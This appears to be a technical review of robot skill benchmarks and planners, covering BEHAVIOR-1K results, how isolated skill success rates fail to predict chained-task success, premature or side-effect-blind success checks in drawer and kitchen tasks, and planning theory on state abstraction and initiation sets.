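The July study's high success rates for skills tested alone do not hold for all BEHAVIOR-1K skills. In *Behavior-Skill*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested every skill in 500 demonstrations from 50 tasks, judging success by exact goals in the simulator. Their version of π0.5 completed an average of 48.4% of the skills in each demonstration, and picking up objects was among the skill types it performed worst on. The two studies trained their models differently and chose different tasks, so the success check cannot be the only reason their results differ.

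The success rate of one type of skill also varied greatly between tasks. In a smaller experiment, a π0.5 model opened the door 9% of the time when making popcorn and 78% when cooking hot dogs. The July study's seven successes in seven attempts may reflect which doors it included as much as the skill itself.

Compounding alone can explain some large gaps between performance on isolated skills and on complete tasks. One model completed 75% of the eight skills needed for popcorn when each started from a saved state, but its Q for the whole task was 10%. If the skills' success rates average 75% and their failures are independent, the chance of completing all eight is at most 0.75⁸, which is also 10%. Hand-offs may have caused some of the failures, but these two numbers aren't evidence of that.

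### The 2026 competition

The BEHAVIOR Challenge expanded to 100 tasks in 2026 and cut its time limit from 2 to 1.5 times the average human time, but results still improved greatly. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning team, The North Star, completed 48.2% of its hidden test runs, with an average Q of 0.683. A team of the same name came fourth in 2025 with 7.6%.

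He and colleagues came second with 41.2%. On public test runs, their system completed 38.1% of attempts at the 50 tasks from 2025 and 43.8% of attempts at the new ones, so easier new tasks cannot explain most of the progress. The table compares their public results, averaged over 30 runs per task, with progress in the July study.

| Task | July study: average progress | He and colleagues: full success |
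|---|---|---|
| Turn on radio | 50.0% | 67% |
| Make microwave popcorn | 45.8% | 97% |
| Move boxes to storage | 30.0% | 93% |
| Pick up trash | 22.2% | 100% |
| Put shoes on rack | 11.9% | 67% |
| Bring in wood | 10.3% | 87% |
| Cook hot dogs | 10.3% | 87% |
| Set mousetraps | 8.3% | 83% |
| Freeze pies | 6.4% | 10% |
| Hide Easter eggs | 0.0% | 17% |

The newer system averaged 71% full success on these ten tasks, even though full success is the harder measure. The July system's poor results on chained skills were therefore due to a weakness of that system and are not inevitable in long tasks.

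The newer system uses Cosmos 3, a model that predicts future video as well as robot actions. It keeps a short visual history, and a separate network estimates how far the task has progressed. The system also switches to specialised versions of the model for picking, placing, opening and closing. It differs from the July system in so many ways that the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from better hand-offs.

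The system still cannot complete some tasks. It never made a pizza in 30 attempts, although in Stanford HAI's *BEHAVIOR Challenge Charts the Way Forward for Domestic Robotics*, Ruohan Zhang, who co-led the benchmark, called this one of the easier tasks.

Language-model agents have also become better at controlling robots. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an agent called Astra had an average Q of 0.639 on 14 tasks, compared with 0.108 for π0.5. The researchers had selected tasks that were hard for π0.5, so the gap would probably be smaller on a representative sample. He and colleagues also describe a SenseNova system in which GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot and completed 37 of 100 tasks, with one run each. Each task took more than 400 minutes on average, including preparation.

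### How stable the scores are

Success rates for individual tasks are still imprecise. Rasouli and colleagues reran the 2025 winner's published model and found that its scores on some tasks differed from the official ones by more than 27 percentage points. They suspect that small random differences in the simulator's lighting and rendering caused the gaps, but ordinary sampling error may be enough to explain them. If a robot's true success rate is 50%, its success rates in two sets of ten runs will differ by 30 points or more about a quarter of the time.

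He and colleagues show how much selection can inflate a score. When they took the best result for each test instance from all their past configurations, success rose from about 41% to 79.5%. The competition forbids this kind of selection, since an earlier version's success doesn't help a robot working in a home. Still, the higher figure suggests that the system was capable of succeeding on most of the instances it failed.

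Scores can also fall on new test runs. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that its A²-MEAS system completed 45.4% of public runs but only 32.0% of runs in the official hidden test. With 1,000 public and 2,000 hidden runs, chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The developers may have made choices that suited the public instances. The system from He and colleagues scored almost the same on both sets.

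Even a precise Q-score measures only how the run ended. A robot that drops a mixer on the way to the cabinet but still puts it there gets the same credit as one that carries it carefully. Rasouli and colleagues removed credit for goals whose objects the robot had dropped, mishandled or left tipped over. This lowered the 2025 winner's average on 20 tasks from 0.256 to 0.239. The decrease is small partly because the robot failed so often that many of the objects it mishandled had earned it no credit in the first place.

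## Side effects and success credited too early in drawer and kitchen tasks

BEHAVIOR-1K's Q-score depends only on how a run ends. Many other robot tests use the more generous "success once" measure, which requires the goal to hold only for a moment, as in CALVIN's rule for ending an instruction. According to the documentation for ManiSkill, a robot simulator, researchers typically report this measure. The Farama Foundation's documentation for Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, gives the same rule. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a paper on training robots with rewards from a video-language model, explicitly counts lifting an object for an instant as success.

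In three studies from autumn 2026, some steps counted as done even though the robot had disrupted the task or had not finished the step.

### A library of skills for drawers and blocks

*Agent Priors-Guided Policy Learning* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents APPL, a system that learns skills from a few demonstrations. One language-model agent cuts complete demonstrations into skills, such as opening a drawer. For each skill, it proposes several structural priors, which are assumptions about what the movement depends on. For example, a grasp might depend only on the gripper's position relative to the block, so it should still work when the block is moved. The system trains a separate policy for each prior, so its skill library holds several versions of every skill.

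A second agent, the planner, reads a description of each version that covers the prior, the states the version trained on, and the conditions for starting and ending it. For every call, the planner picks a version and sets a time limit of at most 300 steps, or 15 seconds, along with conditions for stopping early, which are in effect a new success check. For example, it could tell a grasping skill to stop once the gripper is less than 3 centimetres wide and the object has risen more than 4 centimetres.

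Two of the five ManiSkill tasks involve a drawer. In drawer exchange, the robot opens the drawer, moves a red block from the drawer to a pad, and puts a blue block inside. The goal is met when the drawer is open by more than 26 centimetres and both blocks are in place. In the other, the robot takes a block out of a low tunnel, stores it in the drawer and closes the drawer.

APPL had twelve demonstrations of each task. When the researchers moved the objects outside the demonstrated positions, APPL completed 20 of 40 runs, compared with 4 for a single policy trained on whole tasks. In drawer exchange, APPL completed only 3 of 8.

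### A grasp that closes the drawer

In drawer exchange, the grasping skill sometimes pushed the drawer shut after the opening skill had worked. The opening skill's success rate would rightly count that attempt as a success. No version of the opening skill could reopen the drawer from the arm's new position, because the demonstrations contained no recoveries.

This kind of side effect undoes earlier progress. A planner that relied only on operators would continue as if the drawer were still open, since the operator for grasping lists no effect on it. APPL's planner receives the current state before every call, including how far the drawer is open, so it could detect the problem but had no skill to solve it. The robot needed either a grasp that avoids the drawer or practice at opening the drawer from awkward positions, so better checking alone would not have been enough. The skill library did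 not cause every failure, though, since a scripted planner with access to the simulator's exact state also failed on two of the drawer layouts.

### Success while the block is falling

Another test asked the robot to store a block and leave the drawer open. In a run by a version of APPL without verification, the evaluator credited success because the block was inside the region that counts as the drawer, although it was still moving downwards at about 1.66 metres per second. A freely falling object reaches that speed after dropping about 14 centimetres, and at that speed it covers about 8 centimetres per control step. The block may well have come to rest in the drawer, but the run ended too early to confirm this.

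Jiang and colleagues meant to prevent this by having their evaluator require the goal to hold for 300 steps, but another part of the program stopped the robot at the first step that met the goal. In tests that changed the starting point, the requested end or the combination of skills, all 173 successful runs with a planning agent ended after a single step that met the goal. Of these, 45 came from the complete system and the rest from reduced versions and a comparison system. All 22 successful runs of a version that replaced the agent with a fixed rule ended the same way.

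The researchers therefore claim only that the system reaches its goals, not that the goals stay met. The falling block is the only confirmed case in which something was still moving when the run was counted as a success. Many of the goals, such as a closed drawer, tend to stay met once reached, so a longer test might have rejected few of the other runs.

### How much verification helped

Before finalizing the library, APPL tests each version of a skill from twelve demonstrated starting states. It lets the policy run for one and a half times as long as the demonstration took, then checks the final state. The first agent reads the results, designs a fourth version and writes notes for the planner.

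| Test | With verification | Without verification |
|---|---|---|
| Objects outside their demonstrated positions | 20 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Different starting point or earlier end | 37 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| New combinations of skills | 8 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Verification made a clear difference only in the second test. There, the verified system succeeded in 11 cases where the other failed, and failed in one where the other succeeded. The extra version of each skill may explain some of this gain.

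The result in the first row is due to one task, putting a peg in a hole. Verification lowered success on that task from 8 of 8 runs to 1 of 8, while success on the other four tasks rose from 13 to 19 of 32. One version of the skill for turning the peg had scored 0 out of 12 in verification, so the notes included a warning against routine use. But all 12 runs had met the criterion between steps 347 and 384, and no longer met it by the final check at step 570. A planner that stopped the skill in time could have gone straight on to inserting the peg.

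The check came too late here, unlike with the falling block, where it came too early. But the bad score may be only part of the explanation. In three of the eight layouts, the agent without verification started with the version preferred in the notes, and it still succeeded in all eight.

### Models that command the robot directly

*RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tests general-purpose AI models on a robot with no library of learned skills. At each decision, the model sees three camera images and replies with one command: move the gripper to a position, drive the base, wait or give up. A command lasts up to 10 seconds, and an episode allows 200 decisions.

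When APPL's planner calls the drawer-opening skill, a trained policy supplies the movements. In *RoboQuest*, the model itself must choose where the gripper goes at every stage and judge from the images whether the drawer has opened. A "skill" in *RoboQuest* is therefore a kind of action that the model carries out through a series of commands, with no operator and no separate success check.

Each of the ten tasks takes place in a simulated kitchen, and the robot isn't told something it needs to know, such as which drawer holds an object. The robot ends the task by pressing a button, which freezes the score, and every goal must be met at that moment.

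The best agent, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded in 23.8% of its 500 episodes, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 23.2%. The other four frontier models scored between 2.0% and 13.8%. GPT-6 Astra pressed the button in 85% of episodes, but the task was complete in only 27% of those. Some of the presses on unfinished tasks came when few decisions remained, so the model did not necessarily mistake the task for a finished one.

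The researchers also tested three of the models on separate skills, with the hidden information supplied. Each skill had 20 test scenes, and the goal had to hold for half a second.

| Skill | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to an object and pick it up | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Pick up and place on a counter | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Turn a cube | 100% | 100% | 100% |
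| Open a box when told how | 100% | 90% | 95% |
| Take an object out of an open box | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Take an object out of a drawer or cabinet | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Open a drawer or cabinet | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Slide a shim under a short leg | 35% | 60% | 40% |
| All skills | 80% | 81% | 72% |

Opus 5.5 matched GPT-6 Astra on these tests but completed far fewer full tasks, so physical skill alone does not explain the difference.

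The three models opened drawers and cabinets at much higher rates in full tasks than in isolation, the opposite of the usual pattern. In full tasks, they opened 90%, 78% and 75% of those they tried. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned earlier in the episode how the controls behave. Part of the gap is due to how attempts were counted, because the full-task figures leave out compartments whose handles the gripper never touched or came close to. Leaving out isolated attempts in which the robot never touched the handle raises the isolated rates to about 59%, 71% and 40%, which closes only some of the gap.

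### Reading a label and losing a ball

In one task, three to five identical mugs or bowls stand on the counters. Each holds two loose balls and has a coloured label on its underside. The robot must place each container on the pad that matches its label, with its original two balls inside. To read a label, the robot has to lift or tilt the container, which spills the balls.

In a typical side-effect failure, the robot tilts a mug and gets a clear view of the label, but a ball rolls off the counter onto the floor, where the arm cannot recover it. The robot can still put the mug on the correct pad. Reading and placing have both worked, yet the episode can no longer succeed. The study's partial score would barely reflect the loss. If three mugs stood on the right pads and one lacked a ball, the score would be

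(1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 ≈ 83%.

A robot can reasonably empty a mug to read its label if it keeps the balls from the mug safe. Every scene included an empty bowl to hold them, but the models used it in only 2 to 8 of their 50 episodes. The researchers tracked spilled balls in this task and in another that uses a ball to test whether a stand is level. At the end, about a third of the spilled balls were back in place, 30% had fallen to the floor, 24% lay on the counter and the robot had not tried to return them, and 13% were balls the robot had tried and failed to return.

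To find what caused each failure, Liu and colleagues traced every unmet requirement back to the first error the robot had not repaired. Each failed episode counts equally.

| Cause | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence: the robot never uncovered what it needed to know | 39% | 38% | 41% |
| Wrong decision despite having the evidence | 25% | 34% | 29% |
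| Failed physical action | 23% | 21% | 19% |
| Side effect: the action worked but disturbed something the task needed | 13% | 7% | 12% |

Missing evidence caused three to five times as many failures as side effects did. Most often, the robot saw a drawer or box that hid what it needed but never opened it. When the researchers hid or covered more of the objects, the success rate fell by 8 to 10 percentage points, and the additional failures came from missing evidence.

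The share of failures caused by side effects varied widely between tasks. In levelling the stand, side effects caused 80%, 61% and 83% of the three models' failures, mostly because the test ball rolled off. In seven of the ten tasks, they caused almost none. The category covers only unrepaired damage to things the task needs, so breaking a mug the task doesn't need would not count.

### A bottle left on the table after 24 completed movements

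In *Embodied Task Agents Can Perform Fine Manipulation through Tactile In-Context Learning*, Wang, Huai and colleagues (2026) also let a language model command a robot arm directly. The model, GPT-6, receives images from touch sensors in the fingertips and is given two successful demonstrations before it starts. Adding touch images to those demonstrations raised average success on four simulated tasks from 15.75% to 24.00%.

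After each movement, the controller reports whether the gripper reached the requested position, to within 3 millimetres and 3 degrees. In one failed attempt to lift a bottle, it reported that all 24 movements had reached their targets. The robot had tilted the bottle partway up, but the camera images showed the bottle still leaning. The robot then opened its gripper, lowered it and closed it again, which left the bottle back on the surface. Further attempts to grasp the bottle did not complete the task.

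Those reports were all correct, but they described the gripper, which could have reached the same positions without holding anything. The model had instructions not to infer success from a completed command. It also had current touch images throughout, so better sensing did not prevent this failure. The simulator checked the bottle's position and tilt, but the model never received the result.

An arrival report can still reveal a problem. In another failed attempt, the gripper missed its target and the bottle fell back onto the surface. Wang and colleagues present both episodes as illustrations, so the episodes don't show how often a completed movement leaves the object in the wrong place.

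### Requiring success to last

The simplest remedy for the falling block is to require the goal to hold for several steps in a row. If C is the condition and k the number of steps, the check passes at step t only if

C holds at steps t − k + 1, t − k + 2, …, t.

The half-second rule in *RoboQuest*'s skill tests corresponds to k = 10 at APPL's 20 steps per second. A block falling at 1.66 metres per second would cross a region 10 centimetres deep in about 0.06 seconds, so it could not pass this check until it had settled.

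A half-second wait per skill adds little time. Jiang and colleagues intended their 15-second wait for the final goal, and using it for every skill would add 45 seconds to a chain of three. The robot also has to keep still or hold its grip while it waits. If the policy keeps moving, as it did with the peg, it may destroy a state that the next skill could have used.

Waiting can't detect anything that happens afterwards. A drawer can stay open for the full 15 seconds and still close during the next grasp.

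### Checking at the end

A check at the end of the task detects both the closed drawer and the missing ball, if the goal includes them. *LIBERO-Industry* (Sung, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses such a check for simulated factory tasks in which a robot moves parts on and off conveyor belts. It tests all the goals at a time fixed in advance. None of the five policies tested completed a task in 360 runs each.

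However, the result comes too late for the robot to repair anything and does not show which skill caused the failure. Like BEHAVIOR-1K's Q-score, it also does not capture rough handling or damage to anything outside the goal.

Checking for success at the end of a run excludes momentary success only if reaching the goal isn't what ends the run. APPL's runs stopped as soon as the goal was met, so the final state was also the first successful one. In *RoboQuest*, the robot has to move to a button and press it before the run ends, which usually gives falling objects time to settle.

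### Listing what must not change

A third kind of check looks for changes that should not happen. Li, Eret and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPRO*, applied one to 80 tasks in simulated kitchens, an office and a study. Let G be 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. Let C be 1 if another object moves more than 1 centimetre or turns more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), or if the robot presses on fixed furniture with a sustained force above 10 newtons. The stricter success rate is then

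average of G × (1 − C).

The table gives the results in cluttered scenes.

| Model | Ordinary success | Success without disturbance | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 21% |
| π0 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 30% |
| X-VLA | 0.40 | 0.28 | 30% |

In a cluttered kitchen with a fridge and deep cabinets, π0.5 had an apparent success rate of 0.65, but about 40% of those successes had disturbed something. Counting them as failures lowers the rate to 0.39.

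Someone has to choose the objects and limits for such a check, and any limit will misjudge some cases. Moving a mug 1 centimetre is usually harmless, but it may not be at the edge of a counter. A real robot would also have to track objects that its arm may be hiding.

Some changes are necessary, so banning all of them would be too strict. A robot may have to tip the balls out of a mug and put them back, just as an agent in Craftax may have to give up some health to get iron. The check can also miss harm that is not on the list, such as a spill or damage to the target object itself.

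A robot also shouldn't earn much credit for leaving things alone. One of Sung and colleagues' partial scores counts parts that were already in place at the start, which penalises a robot for knocking them out of place. π0.5 earned 12.5% on this score, although it transferred only 0.4% of the parts it was supposed to move. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by multiplying the two results, so a robot that does nothing scores zero.

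A planner could derive part of the list from its plan. Each fact must stay protected from when a skill makes it true until the last skill or goal that depends on it. In drawer exchange, the drawer has to stay open until the end. When the task is to store a block and close the drawer, the protection must end once the block is inside, or the check would rule out closing the drawer.

With this rule, the robot could stop a grasp as soon as it began to push the drawer shut, perhaps while the drawer was still open wide enough to continue. The rule would not protect a glass that the plan doesn't use, so the robot would still need a general limit on disturbing other objects.

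## How a misleading success rate misleads the planner

A planner that compares skills by their success rates treats every success as equally good. Earlier sections described many successes that were worse than others, such as a grasp that pushed a drawer shut. A small calculation shows how counting them equally can lead a planner to choose the worse of two skills.

### Two ways to open a drawer

Suppose a kitchen robot has to open a drawer and then grasp a cup inside it. It has two skills for opening the drawer, A and B, and an attempt counts as a success if the drawer opens at least 15 centimetres. The robot's hand fits easily when the drawer is open 20 centimetres or more, so that is a good arrival, and a successful attempt that opens it less than that is a poor one.

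| | Skill A | Skill B |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer passes the check | 90% | 80% |
| Share of those arrivals that are good | 70% | 100% |
| Grasp works after a good arrival | 95% | 95% |
| Grasp works after a poor arrival | 20% | no poor arrivals |

The chain success rates are

through A: 0.9 × (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.20) = 0.9 × 0.725 ≈ 0.65

through B: 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76.

A planner that measures success by changes of abstract state ranks A first, by 90% to 80%, but choosing A lowers the chain's success rate by 11 percentage points. If the planner also uses the grasp's isolated success rate of 95%, measured with the drawer fully open, its estimate of the success rate for the chain through A is 85.5%, 20 percentage points too high.

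A higher success rate can make up for some poor arrivals. With these numbers, A would be better if fewer than about 14% of its arrivals were poor, or if the grasp worked more than about 60% of the time after a poor arrival.

The mistake lowers the chain's success rate by more when the robot can retry. Suppose a failed opening leaves the drawer shut, so the robot can try once more with the same odds. A then passes its check 99% of the time and B 96%. The success rate of the chain through B rises to 91%, but that of the chain through A rises only to 72%, because A can pass its check in a poor end state, which triggers no retry.

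### Why the result depends on history

Skills A and B both leave the robot in the abstract state "drawer open, hand empty", but the grasp succeeds 72.5% of the time after A and 95% of the time after B. The abstract process is not Markovian, because the grasp's success rate depends on the previous skill as well as the current abstract state.

This can happen even when every transition is deterministic. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives an example with five states. From state 1, action a leads to state 2a and action b leads to state 2b. Taking action a next leads from 2a to state 3, but from 2b to state 4. If an abstraction merges 2a and 2b, the probability that action a leads from the merged state to state 3 is 1 if the agent got there by action a and 0 if it got there by action b.

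The outcome of an attempt is also part of the history. Suppose a grasp fails after A and leaves the drawer where it was. Of all grasps after A, 0.3 × 0.80 = 24% fail with the drawer in a poor position, and 0.7 × 0.05 = 3.5% fail with it in a good one. After a failure, the probability that the drawer is in a poor position is therefore about 87%, and a second grasp will work only about 30% of the time.

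A planner that uses the abstract state anyway needs a single probability for each step. The usual way to get one is a weighted average over the ground states s that share the abstract state z:

P(z′ | z, o) = Σ w(s) × P(z′ | s, o), where the weights w(s) add up to 1.

A natural choice for w(s) is how often the agent visits each ground state. In the drawer example, if w is the total weight on good arrivals, the planner's success rate for the grasp is 0.95w + 0.20(1 − w). The weight depends on which skills produced the planner's records:

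| Source of the grasping records | Weight on good arrivals | Grasp rate | Predicted chain, A | Predicted chain, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill B, or prepared starts | 1.00 | 95.0% | 85.5% | 76.0% |
| A and B, tried equally often | 0.84 | 83.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |
| Skill A | 0.70 | 72.5% | 65.3% | 58.0% |
| Actual chain success | | | 65.3% | 76.0% |

The planner chooses A whatever the weight, because it multiplies the same grasp rate by 0.9 for A and by 0.8 for B. More data would not help, because a planner that always uses A measures the grasp rate only after A. It eventually predicts A's chain success rate exactly, so its records show no error, but it still underestimates B because it applies the same grasp rate there. AgentOWL's table, which stores one ground state for each abstract state, is the extreme case in which a single state has all the weight.

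In this example, the planner could avoid the mistake by remembering which skill it ran last, but that isn't always enough. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) describes a four-state process in which an agent can repeat an action any number of times while its abstract state stays the same. The next result depends on where the agent was before the first repetition. Similarly, the robot might open the drawer, wipe the counter ten times and then reach for the cup.

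Exact weights would therefore have to change with the agent's whole history, which would require keeping a probability for every ground state. Allen and colleagues also warn that fixed weights become wrong when the agent's policy changes, as it does throughout learning.

### When planning with skills is sound

Konidaris and colleagues identify a type of skill that avoids the problem, called a subgoal option. In its strong form, where the skill ends does not depend on where it began:

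P(s′ | s, o) = P(s′ | o) for every starting state s in the initiation set.

The skill may still end in different states by chance. Skill A qualifies if, from every starting state, 70% of its runs end in a good state. In the weak form, the end states may depend on the starting state, as long as the chance that each later skill can run does not.

With subgoal options, the planner can split the abstract state "drawer open" into two, "A has just finished" and "B has just finished". Konidaris and colleagues arrange these states in a graph with one node per skill. Each link gives the probability that the second skill can run where the first ends. If the probability that a skill can run in each state is set to its success rate there, the link to the grasp is 0.725 from A and 0.95 from B, and the planner ranks the two chains correctly.

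For a plan of any length, the calculation needs a distribution of end states and a precondition for each skill. Let Z₀ be the distribution of starting states and Iⱼ the initiation set of the j-th skill. The chance that this skill can run, given that all the earlier ones have, is

eⱼ = ∫ P(s ∈ Iⱼ) × Zⱼ₋₁(s) ds,

and the plan's probability is e₁ × e₂ × … × eₙ. Zⱼ is the distribution of states after the j-th skill, counting only the runs that got that far.

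A skill's success rate can change when the runs in which an earlier skill failed are left out. Suppose the robot opens the drawer with A and then has to grasp two cups, and the first grasp doesn't move the drawer. The drawer is in a good position in 92% of the runs that complete the first grasp, compared with 70% before that grasp. The second grasp therefore works about 89% of the time, and the whole chain succeeds 58% of the time. Using the average grasp rate of 72.5% for both grasps would have predicted 47% for the chain, so ignoring history can also make a planner too pessimistic.

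Many skills are not subgoal options. In an example from Konidaris and colleagues, a robot that walks through the door it is facing may end up in any of several rooms. Defining a separate skill for each door solves the problem, because each skill then leads to only one room.

James, Rosman and Konidaris automate this splitting in *Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning* (2019). Their method sorts recorded attempts into groups with similar end states and makes each group a separate skill. If the attempts in two groups began in largely the same states, it merges the groups, because the difference between their results was probably due to chance.

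If A's poor arrivals all came from attempts that started with the robot to the left of the handle, this method would split A into two skills. The planner could then use A only when the robot was to the right of the handle. If good and poor arrivals came from the same starting positions, A would remain one skill with two possible outcomes.

Konidaris and colleagues found that exact sets are fragile when an agent has to learn them. In their simulated playroom, one skill moves the agent's hand to within a certain distance of an object, and another works only within that same distance. If the learned boundary of either set is slightly off, a workable plan can look impossible. With probabilities, a small error in the overlap between the sets lowers the plan's estimated success only a little.

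Planning is fast when the sets are right. In the playroom, which has 33 state variables, an ordinary symbolic planner took under 3 milliseconds to find a plan requiring 13 skills.

### A bound on the value lost

Learned skills rarely meet these conditions exactly. In *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options*, Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris (2024) prove a bound on the error in a policy's value when it is estimated with an approximate abstract model.

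Let Q(s, o) be the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it runs skill o from ground state s and then follows a given policy. Q(z, o) is the model's estimate from abstract state z. The theorem makes two assumptions, which must hold for every skill and for every ground state s that the model includes in z:

- ‖T(s′ | s, o) − T̃(s′ | z, o)‖₁² ≤ ε_T, where T is the true distribution of end states and T̃ is the model's prediction
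- |R(s, o) − R̃(z, o)|² ≤ ε_R, where R is the true reward for running the skill and R̃ is the model's prediction

The double bars stand for the total absolute difference between the two distributions. Then, for any policy that chooses skills from the abstract state,

|Q(s, o) − Q(z, o)| ≤ (√ε_R + γ × V_max × √ε_T) / (1 − γ),

where V_max is the largest possible value and γ is the discount factor.

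The drawer example shows how demanding the assumptions are. The grasp works 95% of the time from a good arrival and 20% from a poor one. The end-state probabilities in these two cases differ by at least 1.5 in total, so any single prediction must be off by at least 0.75 for one of them. With perfectly predicted rewards, V_max = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is at least 0.9 × 0.75 / 0.1 = 6.75. No value can exceed 1, so the bound places no useful limit on the error here. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1, the model would have to predict the grasp's success rate to within about half a percentage point from every state.

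The assumptions are about the worst state, while training reduces the average error over the states in the data. If poor arrivals are rare, the average error can be small even when the model is badly wrong about them. The bound also applies only to the skills as they were when the agent measured them, so it does not cover later changes.

The theorem covers only policies that treat all open drawers alike, so it does not compare the planner with one that can see the ground state. A robot that noticed the drawer wasn't open far enough could pull it further before grasping. If the reward comes from a check that accepts the wrong cup, a model can predict the reward perfectly while the robot keeps fetching that cup.

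### A chain in which separate testing was nearly enough

The drawer example assumes that poor arrivals are common and do a lot of harm, which was not the case in the pick-and-lift chain that Nouri and colleagues reported in 2026. Each skill's conditional success rate stayed within 0.03 of its isolated rate, so a planner that multiplied the isolated rates would have overestimated the chain's success rate by only about five percentage points.

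The training method probably helped most. Once a skill was reliable, the researchers ran it 500 times and saved the full simulator state each time it passed its check. They trained the next skill from randomly chosen saved states. The isolated tests apparently started from these states too. If so, the tests included the poor starting states that the preceding skill left, and their results should be close to the conditional rates.

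The chain was also simple. The skills always ran in the same order, so each had to follow only one other skill. The checks used exact positions and contacts from the simulator. The reaching skill could not rotate or close the gripper, which limited the poses in which it could end. A script closed the fingers and began the lift, and the lifting skill then kept the gripper shut.

Similar training could make the simple success count work in the drawer example. If the grasping skill practised on drawers that A had opened and learned to succeed from more than 60% of poor arrivals, A would become the better choice.

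In a second test, Nouri and colleagues kept the three skills unchanged and added a fourth that placed the cube on another cube. It also trained from states in which its predecessor had succeeded. Training stopped when the skill reached 95% success in three evaluations in a row or the training budget ran out. In the full chain, the skill succeeded in 322 of the 385 runs that reached it, or 84%. Training on the predecessor's end states therefore does not guarantee that a skill will succeed as often in the chain as in training, although some versions of this skill may have run out of training before reaching 95%.

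In a navigation task from the same paper, testing the skills separately was far from enough. An agent in a four-room building has one skill for walking to a chosen square and another for crossing a doorway. Both skills reached a 95% success rate in training, but chains of them succeeded only 55.5% of the time in new layouts. No goal is more than two doorways away, so a direct plan needs at most five skill calls. If each call succeeded 95% of the time, a five-call plan would succeed 77% of the time.

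Poor hand-offs are an unlikely explanation, because the doorway skill trained from the square where the walking skill stops, and the walking skill trained from all over its room. But the walking skill trained in only one room, so its success rate may have been lower in the new ones. Nouri and colleagues do not report separate rates for those rooms. A success rate measured in isolation can mislead a planner because it was measured in a different place from where the skill is used, even if the preceding skill hands off well.

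### What each remedy needs to know

When separate testing isn't enough, the planner needs more information or more skills. Four remedies are common.

| Remedy | What it needs to know |
|---|---|
| Learn where each skill works | The true result of attempts from many different starting states |
| Weigh skills by estimated success | Each skill's chance of success from the current state |
| Refine the abstract state | Which hidden differences affect later skills, and how to detect them |
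| Learn recovery skills | When something has gone wrong, and whether the usual skills can finish the task from a given state |

An agent can learn a skill's initiation set from experience instead of relying on a designer's guess. In skill chaining, which Klissarov and colleagues describe, the agent starts with the last skill and trains a classifier to predict where that skill works. That region becomes the goal of the skill before it, and the process repeats back to the start. In the drawer example, opening the drawer would then count as a success only if it left the agent in a state where the next skill works. A's success rate would fall from 90% to 63%, B's would stay at 80%, and the planner would choose B.

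Learning the region is harder while the skill is still improving. Bagaria, Abbatematteo and colleagues point out in *Effectively Learning Initiation Sets in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that old failures still lower a state's estimated success rate after the skill has improved enough to succeed from it. If the agent then avoids the state, it gets no practice there, so the region tends to shrink and seldom grows again. Labelling whole attempts as successes or failures also wastes information, because a failed attempt may have gone well until its last moment.

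Their method estimates the probability I(s) that the current version of the skill will succeed from state s. After each step to a new state s′, it moves I(s) towards

1 if s′ meets the skill's goal, and I(s′) otherwise.

A state that leads to promising states gets credit even if the attempt later fails. The estimate, I(s), can also determine how much old records count. If I(s) is now 0.9, an old success from s has a weight of 0.9 and an old failure a weight of 0.1. To stop the region from shrinking too far, the method adds states the agent has rarely tried and states where the skill's success rate is changing.

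Bagaria and colleagues report that this produced more accurate initiation sets, and sooner, than earlier methods in a four-room grid and the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*. It also helped an agent solve a maze that the comparison agents could not.

The planner can use these estimates to predict where the grasp will work, but not where A and B will leave the drawer. To choose between A and B in advance, it also needs the distribution of states in which each one ends. If the grasp's success check accepts the wrong cup, the agent will learn where it can reliably pick up that cup.

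In SayCan, a robot system from 2022, a language model rated how well each skill suited the instruction, and the system multiplied that rating by the skill's estimated chance of success from the current state. According to Bagaria and colleagues, the estimates came from the value functions of skills trained beforehand, and the designers had to choose the rewards so that the values would work as probabilities.

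Such a system can avoid a skill that is unlikely to work now, but it may still choose badly between A and B. If both suit the instruction equally well, A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.8, so the system picks A. Its estimate for the grasp would drop to 0.2 only after the drawer had been left not open far enough. It could then pull the drawer further, if it had a skill for that.

Refining the abstract state shows the planner the difference in advance. For example, the designer could split "drawer open" into "open 15 to 20 centimetres" and "open 20 centimetres or more". SCALAR uses a related remedy, correcting the operator (the planner's description of a skill) instead of refining the state.

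In a simulation by James and colleagues, a robot has a skill for moving inward from the end of a corridor. The robot recognises places only by the walls and windows nearby, and all the corridor ends look the same. The skill therefore seems to lead to one of two kinds of junction with equal probability, although its result is never random. Adding a label for the robot's location makes the result predictable.

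The labels have to be relearned in each environment. In *Learning Abstract and Transferable Representations for Planning* (James, Rosman and Konidaris, 2022), an agent reused its general descriptions of objects across five Minecraft levels but had to relearn the parts that depended on location.

An agent can also learn which distinctions to keep. Allen and colleagues do this without rewards by training one network to identify which action led from one abstract state to the next, and another to tell real pairs of successive states from false ones. They prove that conditions based on these two abilities are sufficient for a Markov abstraction, although training meets those conditions only approximately.

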